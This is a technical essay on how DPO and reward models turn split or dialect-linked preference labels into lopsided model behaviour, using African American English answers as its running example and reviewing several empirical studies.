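Hiring more AAE speakers would not settle the other disagreements, because speakers themselves differ over whether they want a machine to use their dialect, whether a cooking question is casual enough for it, and whether being understood is all they need. Stating the setting in the instructions might settle some of these disagreements.

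Agreement could even fall. If annotators who don't speak AAE pick A 90% of the time, two of them will disagree 18% of the time. If AAE speakers were as divided over the bread pair as they may have been over the two agents in the experiment, with 61% to 70% choosing the standard one, two of them would disagree 42% to 48% of the time. The new panel would have replaced a shared misreading with a real difference of opinion, but a developer who looked only at the agreement rate would conclude that the panel was worse.

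## What DPO learns from conflicting labels

Every vote on the bread pair enters the DPO loss in the same way, whoever cast it and however the panel divides. For a single pair with many votes, a short calculation shows that training would settle on a result far more lopsided than the vote.

### A split vote on one pair

Suppose a share $p$ of the annotators prefer A to B, and the dataset keeps every vote. Let $d$ be A's lead over B in the implicit scores:

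$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right]$$

Each vote for A adds $-\log\sigma(d)$ to the loss and each vote for B adds $-\log\sigma(-d)$, so the average is

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$. Training widens the lead while the model's implied preference for A is below the vote share, narrows it when the implied preference is above, and settles where the two are equal. At that point

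$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds between the two answers change from the reference model's by the log-odds of the vote divided by β. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore changes by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5, so with β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

The exponent makes the choice of β very important, and researchers choose quite different values. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used 0.5, while Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used 0.01. The factors at the optimum would be:

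| Votes for A | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.08 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 58 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 90% | 81 | 3.5 billion | about 3 × 10⁹⁵ |

No training run gets near the largest of these numbers. They show which way the loss pushes, and how hard.

At the optimum, the implicit scores accurately reflect the disagreement, giving a 60% chance that a random annotator prefers A. However, if the model started with even odds and was trained with β = 0.1, it would write A about 98% of the time, counting only these two answers. It would reproduce the 60/40 split only if β were 1.

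DPO is working as intended here. It trains a model to give answers that score well, and there is some reason to choose the more popular answer when a chatbot can give a stranger only one. But the two people in five who preferred B would hardly ever see that answer.

An even split leaves the ratio of the two answers' probabilities where the reference model had it, because the log-odds of a 50/50 vote are zero. If that model was four times as likely to write the standard answer as the dialect one, the trained model will be too. With β = 0.1, though, the dialect answer would need only 53.5% of the vote to become equally likely.

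### One label looks like a unanimous vote

Most datasets keep only one label per pair. If two of three annotators choose A and the dataset keeps all three votes, $p$ is two thirds and the target factor at β = 0.1 is 1,024. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, $p$ is 1, its log-odds are infinite and there is no finite target. The slope $\sigma(d) - 1$ is negative for every finite $d$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. This is true whether the label came from one person or from a unanimous panel of a thousand.

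*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set each answer's probability freely. Every optimum of the loss then sends the ratio to infinity, whatever the value of β, though a larger β slows the growth. Fisch and colleagues point out that real datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few at most, while models have billions of adjustable weights, so the assumptions are less artificial than they sound. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) makes the same observation and contrasts DPO with IPO, a variant that stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size.

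Real models don't get to infinity, partly because each pair has less effect on training as its gap grows. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair's weight as $1 - \sigma(d)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the gap reaches 2, and 0.007 when it reaches 5. With a small β, this weakening comes late. At β = 0.1, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed by a factor of nearly 500 million by the time the gap reaches 2.

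Developers also often limit the number of training steps to avoid overfitting. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, therefore build their theory around runs that end while the loss is still fairly close to its starting value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports stopping early. It reports that models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters consistently over-optimise, meaning that further progress on the training objective stops improving the model.

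The most important limit for dialect is that pairs share weights. Suppose there are 100 pairs like the bread pair, each with one label, and 66 favour the standard answer while 34 favour the dialect answer. If the model uses the same weights to choose the variety in all of them, the opposing labels partly offset each other, and the choice settles near the 66/34 target, as if one pair had received 100 votes. If training goes on long enough for the model to memorise individual pairs, each gap can keep growing in the direction of its own label. A short run is therefore likely to learn the pool's majority preference, and a long one may also learn the individual votes.

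Raising β does not reliably soften the result. Gao and colleagues found that higher values generally didn't help, and sometimes hurt, on data with deliberately wrong labels. Raising the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) did significant harm.

### Random flips and dialect-linked flips

A *flip* is a label that points the opposite way from the preference the developer wants to learn. In the simplest model, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse, every label has the same chance $e$ of flipping, regardless of the pair or the annotator. If the true share for an answer is $p$, the observed share is

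$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what this does:

$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Random label flips only move the split closer to even. With 20% flips, a 60% share becomes 56%, and the factor at β = 0.1 falls from 58 to 11. As long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the more popular answer remains more popular, so the model learns the right preference, but too weakly.

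More data can make up for this kind of noise, but the amount needed rises steeply with the fraction of flipped labels, $e$. In Im and Li's analysis, when the preferences are hard to separate, the number of examples needed for a reliable result grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$. Compared with no flips, this factor is 2.8 times as large at 20% flips and 25 times as large at 40%.

Flips that depend on dialect behave differently. Suppose the question comes from an AAE speaker, and that dialect speakers choose the dialect answer 70% of the time while other annotators choose it 30% of the time. If 90% of the annotators are others, the observed share is

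$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.34$$

DPO therefore favours the standard answer by a factor of about 760 at β = 0.1. If it were trained only on the dialect speakers' votes, it would favour the dialect answer by a factor of about 4,800. More labels from the same pool of annotators wouldn't correct this or any other leaning the pool shares. The dialect answer would get more than half of the votes only if dialect speakers made up more than half of the annotators.

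Random flipping would turn 70% into 34% only at a rate of $e = 0.9$, which is implausibly high. A corrected loss that assumes random flips at a rate below one half would therefore push the estimate further towards the standard answer.

The 34% is a fair summary of what this pool of annotators prefers, but most people who ask questions in AAE are not in the pool. Whether the figure is wrong therefore depends on whom the model is for.

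The figure of 70% is also high, since most AAE speakers in the experiment with scripted agents preferred the standard answer. Suppose speakers chose the dialect answer 35% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time, for a pooled share of 12.5%. Both groups and the pooled votes would favour the standard answer, but pooling would still greatly overstate the strength of the speakers' preference. At β = 0.1, training on the speakers' own votes would favour the standard answer by a factor of about 490. Training on the pooled votes would favour it by a factor of about 280 million, nearly eliminating an answer that speakers chose about a third of the time.

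Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations of a simple linear model, where the true preference is a known direction in a space of features. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the learned direction was off by about 0.15 radians (9 degrees) in both designs. DPO's error was 0.38 radians (22 degrees) with random flips and 0.59 radians (34 degrees) with feature-linked flips. The feature-linked design also used skewed features, so the comparison isn't exact.

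The total error was almost the same size in both cases, at 63% and 67% of the length of the true preference vector. A developer who looked only at total error would miss that feature-linked flips had turned the model's learned preferences further from the true direction. Random flips also caused some error in direction, because a finite sample never balances perfectly. That error should vanish with enough data and symmetric features, but the error from feature-linked flips can remain.

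### Hidden context

The annotator's dialect affects the label but is missing from the training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a variable *hidden context*. Their definition also covers the annotator's income or mood, the instruction the annotator was following, and the day of the week. A model that isn't given the context has to combine all the contexts into one score.

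Their opening example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the few who needed the money.

A numerical version shows how the votes hide this. Suppose 60% of people gain 3 units of benefit from answer A compared with B, and 40% gain 10 units from B compared with A. If each person votes according to the logistic formula, the share for A is

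$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.57$$

DPO favours A by a factor of about 18 at β = 0.1. But the mean benefit of A over B is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.2$, so B is better on average.

The votes give the wrong result because each one counts the same, however strong the preference behind it. Someone who gains 3 units from an answer already chooses it 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can add at most 5 percentage points. If the minority gained 100 units from B instead of 10, the share for A would still be 57%.

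Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fix this in general, even with unlimited comparisons. In their model, a person in a given context always picks the answer with the higher benefit. A therefore gets 60% of the votes whether the minority gains 1 or 10 units from B. The mean benefit is higher for A in the first case and for B in the second, but the data are identical.

Ranking answers by votes usually gives the same order as ranking them by mean benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but dialect does not, because an annotator's background changes the score of the AAE answer much more than the choice between two standard English answers.

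Mean benefit is a debatable target. It requires a common scale for different people's gains, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend it on technical grounds. Votes reveal only differences between scores, so all of a group's scores could rise or fall by the same amount without changing any vote. Under mild conditions, a weighted average of the groups' scores is the only rule whose ranking of the answers is unaffected by such shifts. Under a rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off group", they can change the ranking. This is a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't settle how to measure one person's gain against another's.

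### More than two answers

When a prompt has several possible answers, the votes may not fit any single set of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what standard preference learning does in that case. It ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the alternatives:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

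Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and the probability averages over all hidden contexts. The name comes from a voting rule that scores each candidate by its position on every ballot. The result assumes unlimited data, comparisons between answers drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats this result as one case of a wider pattern, in which a loss function works as a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose.

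Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO. For each prompt, the answers whose probability rises most relative to the reference model are those with the highest Borda count. With only two answers, this is just the vote share. With three, the result can favour an answer that nobody likes much. In one of their examples, three equally large groups score summaries by length:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
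|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean score, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. At β = 0.1, DPO makes the medium summary only about 14% more likely relative to either of the others. The bigger problem is that DPO doesn't favour the short and long summaries, which a policy that maximised the mean score would make 28 times as likely relative to the medium one.

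The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. In another example, two groups are almost tied between a first and a second answer. Raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data. The near-tie makes this example unusually sensitive, but Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal when they applied the method to a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying electric cars.

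For the bread question, a developer could therefore change whether the standard or the AAE answer ranks higher without collecting another vote between them. Adding many comparisons with a third answer, such as one in slangy standard English, might be enough.

The best evidence that hidden context affects real models comes from a dataset in which annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. The combined model had learned a blend of the two criteria that matched neither set of instructions.

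### When the prompt reveals the dialect

DPO learns a probability for each answer *given the prompt*, so information in the prompt isn't hidden from the model. The grammar of the bread question, for example, reveals a good deal about how the user speaks. In principle, the model could learn to answer AAE questions in AAE and other questions in the standard variety.

For that to happen, the labels on AAE prompts have to differ from the labels on other prompts, and the difference has to be large enough to change the majority. Take the same speakers and non-speakers as before, and suppose that everyone chooses the dialect answer only 10% of the time when the question is in standard English:

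| Who judges, and what the prompt looks like | Share for the dialect answer | What DPO favours |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, standard prompt | 10% | Standard answer |
| The mixed pool, AAE prompt | 34% | Standard answer |
| AAE speakers only, AAE prompt | 70% | Dialect answer |

With the mixed pool, the visible dialect changes how strongly the model favours the standard answer but not which answer it favours. If AAE speakers label the AAE prompts, the model learns to favour a different answer for each dialect. A clear instruction to match the user's dialect could have the same effect with other annotators, if they can judge the answers.

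Many prompts contain no sign of the user's dialect. An AAE speaker who types "bread not rising cold kitchen" has left out all the grammar that would identify it. If 10% of the people who type those words speak AAE, and annotators from each user's own background judge the answers, the share of labels favoring the dialect answer is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 16%. The model will answer in standard English, which is probably right because the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking.

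Even a prompt full of AAE doesn't show whether its writer wants a reply in AAE. In the third row of the table, 30% of the votes still go to the standard answer, perhaps from people who want a chatbot to understand their dialect but not use it. That preference is also hidden context, and information about the dialect can't reveal it.

A further obstacle is that the model uses the same weights for AAE and standard prompts. If AAE prompts are rare, most of the training signal about "be working slow" comes from standard prompts, where annotators reject it, and the model may learn to reject it in AAE prompts too. How far this happens probably depends on how differently the model represents the two kinds of prompt. Im and Li found that noisy labels harmed models less when their internal representations separated positive and negative examples more widely. The separation varied between models as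 well as datasets. On one behaviour, it was 3.3 for a small Llama model, 5.1 for a larger one and 7.2 for the larger one's instruction-tuned version. By the same reasoning, it will be hard to train a model to answer AAE and standard prompts differently if it represents them almost identically, though Im and Li didn't test this.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of flips directly by taking a dataset, reversing some of its labels and training on the result. Gao and colleagues did this with a model of 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions as an assistant. A larger reward model, trained on human choices, served as the source of correct labels. The researchers then corrupted those labels in three ways:

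- They flipped every label with the same probability.
- They drew each label from a logistic formula, so that flips were common between answers with similar scores and rare between very different ones.
- They added random errors to the scores before comparing them, which also concentrates flips on close pairs.

They measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the trained model's output to the output of the model before DPO. At the same overall rate, the three kinds of flip did about equal harm. Below a 30% flip rate, each 10-point increase in flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above half when 45% of labels were flipped, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

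This resilience is less surprising because the logistic flips match the disagreement that DPO assumes. When the temperature in the logistic formula is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Gao and colleagues would count the disagreement this model produces as 20% to 25% noise on the Reddit data and 25% to 30% on the assistant data. The kind of flip still made some difference, since removing low-confidence pairs helped when the flips fell on close pairs but not when they were uniform.

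Im and Li compared uniform flips with flips concentrated on uncertain pairs in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, using DPO and two related methods. They trained it on statements that do or don't fit a given behaviour, then measured accuracy on statements it hadn't seen. How accuracy changed with noise depended more on the behaviour than on the kind of flip. Accuracy held up until the noise was high for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, but began to decline much sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together. The representations of two answers that differ only in dialect may be even closer.

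The latest of these experiments, by Luo and colleagues, fine-tuned a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with uniform flips. The opponent was the same model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels:

| Labels flipped | Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

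The win rate again falls faster as more labels are flipped. The first 10-point increase in the flip rate lowers it by 4.1 points, and the last lowers it by 7.2. These win rates look worse than those of Gao and colleagues mainly because the opponent, a model trained with DPO on clean labels, is stronger. A model can lose to this opponent and still be much better than it was before training.

None of these experiments tied the flips to a dialect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer, since the probability of a flip depends on the individual pair. When it tests a method for correcting flips, it gives the method only length-based features, because a developer's guess about the cause of flips will rarely be exactly right.

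Im and Li expect their guarantee to carry over when each example has its own chance of flipping, with the average chance replacing the uniform one. That can't hold in general if the chance depends on something in the model's input. Suppose 50 of 1,000 preference pairs set a dialect answer against a standard one in reply to an AAE question, and the labels on the other 950 are perfect. On the 50, the mixed pool chooses the dialect answer 34% of the time, so 33 labels contradict the choice that most AAE speakers would make. The average flip rate is 3.3%, which all of these experiments would suggest is nearly harmless. Yet the model would learn the wrong preference for AAE questions, and a test on ordinary prompts would barely detect it.

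## What reward models and fine-tuned models show

If annotators mark down answers in AAE, a model trained on their labels should learn to avoid AAE, and DPO can turn even a modest preference in the labels into a strong one in the model. To test this, researchers would need to have AAE speakers and other annotators judge the same pairs, train two otherwise identical models on the two sets of labels, and compare them. Existing studies each do part of this. Some feed text in different dialects to finished reward models, which shows how the models treat AAE but not where that treatment came from. One compares chat models before and after each stage of training, which helps show when a difference arose. Another trains models on different groups' ratings, which directly tests how the ratings affect the model, but its groups differ in gender, politics and ethnicity rather than dialect.

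### Reward models on translated text

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Five of the 17 were language models trained with DPO, whose implicit scores let them serve as reward models. The researchers removed programming questions, which left 1,843 items, and converted the prompts and answers to AAE with two sets of ten rules. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other respells words to suggest their pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher.

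Every model was less accurate on the AAE version, by 4 percentage points on average and by 1 to 7 points for individual models. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored "1234" higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The test reuses RewardBench's original labels. Some come from human annotators, and others are based on the assumption that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's. The results therefore show how well a reward model still recognises the better answer after translation, but not whether it agrees with AAE speakers, who did not judge these pairs.

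The PIN example also shows a weakness in the method. The rules filled the refusal with phrases such as "deh owner of deh device" but didn't change "1234", because it contains no words. In another item, the correct answer to a division problem became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong answer, "22.5", did not change. An AAE speaker might reject the correct answer as gibberish. The rules also turned "euthanize" into "ufenize" and "manage" into "manned".

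AAE speakers had checked the rules in earlier work, with mixed results. Three speakers judged each grammar rule to be right at least 91.4% of the time. If each change has a 91.4% chance of being right, an answer with ten independent changes has a 41% chance of containing no mistakes. Linguistics students who spoke AAE rated text with the respellings 4.69 out of 5 for keeping its meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

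### Translated and human-written text

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the AAE and standard versions of each text directly. For this they added 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them AAE tweets that people had rewritten in standard English. The results depended heavily on which texts they used:

| | Machine-translated text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Models that scored standard English higher | 17 | 6 |
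| Models that scored AAE higher | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Largest effect towards standard English (*d*) | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| Largest effect towards AAE (*d*) | None | 0.65 |

Unnatural translations are an obvious explanation for the difference. An automatic dialect classifier gave the human-written AAE an average AAE score of 0.39, but the translated answers scored only 0.10, barely above the 0.06 of the original answers. So the translation rules had made the answers odder, but not much more like the AAE people write.

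But the two sets of text differ in other ways. Tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers, and they came without prompts, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty prompt. In the translated set, the AAE text is a rewrite of the standard text, while in the human-written set the standard text is mostly the rewrite. A reward model that gave lower scores to text with any sign of rewriting would favour standard English in the translated set and AAE in the human-written set, which is roughly what happened. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of style by comparing two rewritten versions.

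The comparison closest to the bread pair keeps the prompt in AAE and changes only the answer. All 17 models scored the standard English answer higher, with an average *d* of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in standard English. The user's dialect therefore made little difference to which answer the models rewarded. Many AAE speakers also prefer standard English answers, so the higher score isn't necessarily a mistake. These answers were machine translations too.

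The translations probably explain much of the effect's size. Researchers could test whether they explain all of it by introducing as many misspellings and omissions into the standard answers and checking whether the scores fall as far.

Even a clean result would not show that annotators were biased against AAE. Mire and colleagues could examine public training data for 13 of the models, and its average AAE score was between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's standard answers. If annotators rarely saw AAE answers, they can't have rejected many. Mire and colleagues suggest that this scarcity partly explains the drop in accuracy. If so, the reward models are extrapolating to unfamiliar text, perhaps from a general preference for polished writing, rather than reproducing annotators' judgments of AAE.

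### When only the question changes

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each in a standard and an AAE version with the same correct answer, and ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each problem, Elle calculated

$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{standard}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. A positive value means that the answer scored higher when the question was in standard English. The average was significantly positive for five models, significantly negative for three, and close to zero for the other two. It also varied with the task:

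| Task | Average $\Delta r$ across models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and their direction could change within a model family. A reward model that the research institute Ai2 built on the base version of Llama 8B averaged +0.41, while one built on the instruction-tuned version averaged −0.19.

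The bias Elle found is less regular than a uniform penalty for AAE, which would have produced positive values throughout. The way reward models learn may explain why. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add the same bonus or penalty to all answers to AAE questions without changing its training loss, and nothing in the data determines which it adds.

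For the same reason, $\Delta r$ reveals little about how a chatbot would treat AAE speakers. If every answer to an AAE question loses half a point, the best answer is still the best. Harm would come from a change in the *lead* of a good answer over a bad one:

$$\big[r(x_{\text{standard}}, y_{\text{good}}) - r(x_{\text{standard}}, y_{\text{bad}})\big] - \big[r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_{\text{good}}) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y_{\text{bad}})\big]$$

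The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues comes closer to measuring this quantity, although it changed the dialect of both the questions and the answers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a reward model could score AAE answers lower without having a consistent bias against AAE questions.

Elle also scored word fragments as one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", generally scored higher than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence about dialect, because the two sets of fragments also differ in meaning. Elle trained no models, so these results can't show which stage of training produced them.

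### Before and after each stage of training

An older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), offers some evidence on timing. It used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. Players from the United States, India and Nigeria spoke their own varieties of English. A language model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

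Before fine-tuning, the models did about equally badly on all three varieties, with roughly 5% correct for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning helped with all of them but helped most with American English:

| Fine-tuned version of Mistral | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

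Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. The preference training that followed had a much smaller effect. The DPO step that turned Mistral SFT into the chatbot Zephyr significantly improved results on American English, while the changes to OpenChat were not significant.

Most of the gap therefore appeared before these models had learned from any preference pairs. Fine-tuning may have revealed an existing weakness rather than created one, because a model that gets only 5% to 8% of the answers right has little room to show a difference between dialects. The three groups also played separate games, and some may have been easier to follow.

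GPT-4, rather than human annotators, supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models, and AI annotators have dialect biases too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it tested rated AAE text as less professional in tone than the standard equivalent, and its writers as less educated. A preference dataset can therefore penalise AAE even if no human annotator did.

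Ryan and colleagues also found that a reward model's bias doesn't always reach the model it trains. They used the reward model for a chatbot called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its rankings closely matched American public opinion, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 with Gallup polls. Starling did not acquire these rankings and stayed close to the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that rewards have little influence on subjects that the training prompts don't cover. The same could be true of dialect. If a chatbot never writes AAE during training, a reward model's low scores for AAE answers can't affect it, although the chatbot won't learn to write AAE either.

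### Training on different people's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence of cause, because the study changed whose ratings a model learned from. It recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, on qualities that included toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses varied widely in quality because an uncensored chatbot wrote them, sometimes under instructions such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

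The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o mini, an AI model, scored the results. The middle column below uses the odds ratios from the extended version of the paper:

| Contrast | How the groups rated the same kind of response | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | Women's ratings led to less toxic models, by 0.035 |
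| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating were 27% higher | Liberals' ratings led to more emotionally aware models, by 0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Black participants' odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating were 44% higher | White participants' ratings led to more emotionally aware models, by 0.046 |

In each contrast, the model trained on ratings from the more critical group scored better. Critical raters may give DPO clearer examples of what to avoid. But GPT-4o mini scored the models, and its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to the judgments of White and liberal participants. It matched two human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 responses, which does not rule this out. A fairer test would have each group judge the models trained on its own ratings.

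The significance tests combine results from seven models that were all trained on ratings from the same people, so they show that the effect is consistent across models but not that it would recur with new raters. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings, so they rated at most 39% of the responses in the pool. The two groups may therefore have rated largely different responses, which could explain some of the difference between the models.

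The experiment supports the claim that changing the raters changes the model. It can't support the same claim about dialect, because the researchers didn't record the raters' dialects. Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings but changed how they combined them. Raters had disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of responses. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with a model that had no fine-tuning:

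| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

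The amount of data may explain part of the difference. There were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 responses. Raters fully agreed on about 260 of those responses, which probably explains why that method did so badly. Majority voting is also awkward on a five-point scale, because three raters can easily give three different ratings.

Averaging keeps only one label per response, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating and much better than using a single rater, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. But averaging would also help if the disagreement were mostly random error, since errors partly cancel. The experiment shows that majority voting discards useful information, but not that this information concerns minority views. It measured average toxicity, which can fall without the model serving the people who were outvoted any better.

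### How much comes from pretraining

Developers build reward models and chatbots from language models already trained on a vast amount of text, and these models may treat AAE differently before any annotator is involved. Elle found that nine base models all predicted AAE questions less well than the standard equivalents. The average gap was 0.56 in log-probability per token, which makes a typical AAE token about 57% as likely as a standard one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six language models it tested favoured standard continuations even after AAE text, and that grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features did. Grammar is also the main difference between answers A and B to the bread question.

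Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether such tendencies survive preference training, though they studied values rather than dialect. They had ten existing reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models.

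The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data made the final gap smaller, and Llama and Gemma came close together at roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

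This is strong causal evidence that the choice of base model affects what a reward model rewards. An inherited bias against AAE may be more persistent than these differences in values, because preference data can only correct a bias if they contain relevant examples. Another 100,000 pairs would do little if none of them compared a good AAE answer with a standard one. When an AI model supplies the labels, pretraining can affect the result through both the reward model's base model and the annotator.

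Human annotators may still have an effect. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the preference data grew, so the labels had an influence, and Ali and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by changing the raters. Most plausibly, models acquire an initial preference for the standard variety in pretraining, and preference data rarely contain enough AAE to reverse it. Where AAE does appear, annotators who dislike or misread it would reinforce that preference. No study has yet measured how much pretraining and annotation each contribute.

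Comparing base models, as Christian and colleagues did, may not be enough to measure the bias a reward model inherits from its base model. That method detects only biases that differ between models, and all nine of Elle's base models predicted AAE less well. To detect a bias they share, researchers could train a reward model on natural pairs for which they know how often AAE speakers chose the AAE answer. If speakers chose it in 40% of pairs and the trained model scored it higher in only 25% of new, similar pairs, the shortfall would suggest that training on the labels had not fully overcome what the base model had learned. Repeating the training with other annotators' labels on the same pairs would show how much bias those annotators add.

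## Treating disagreement as error: corrected losses and filtering

Changing the labels changes the model, so developers have good reason to repair unreliable ones. Most repair methods assume that every pair has one true label and that some recorded labels are wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, define the true label as the one annotators would give "in the absence of annotation errors". *When Human Preferences Flip* attributes most flipped labels to outside influences, such as distraction or deliberate tampering. Neither account allows for a group of people who sincerely and consistently prefer the other answer.

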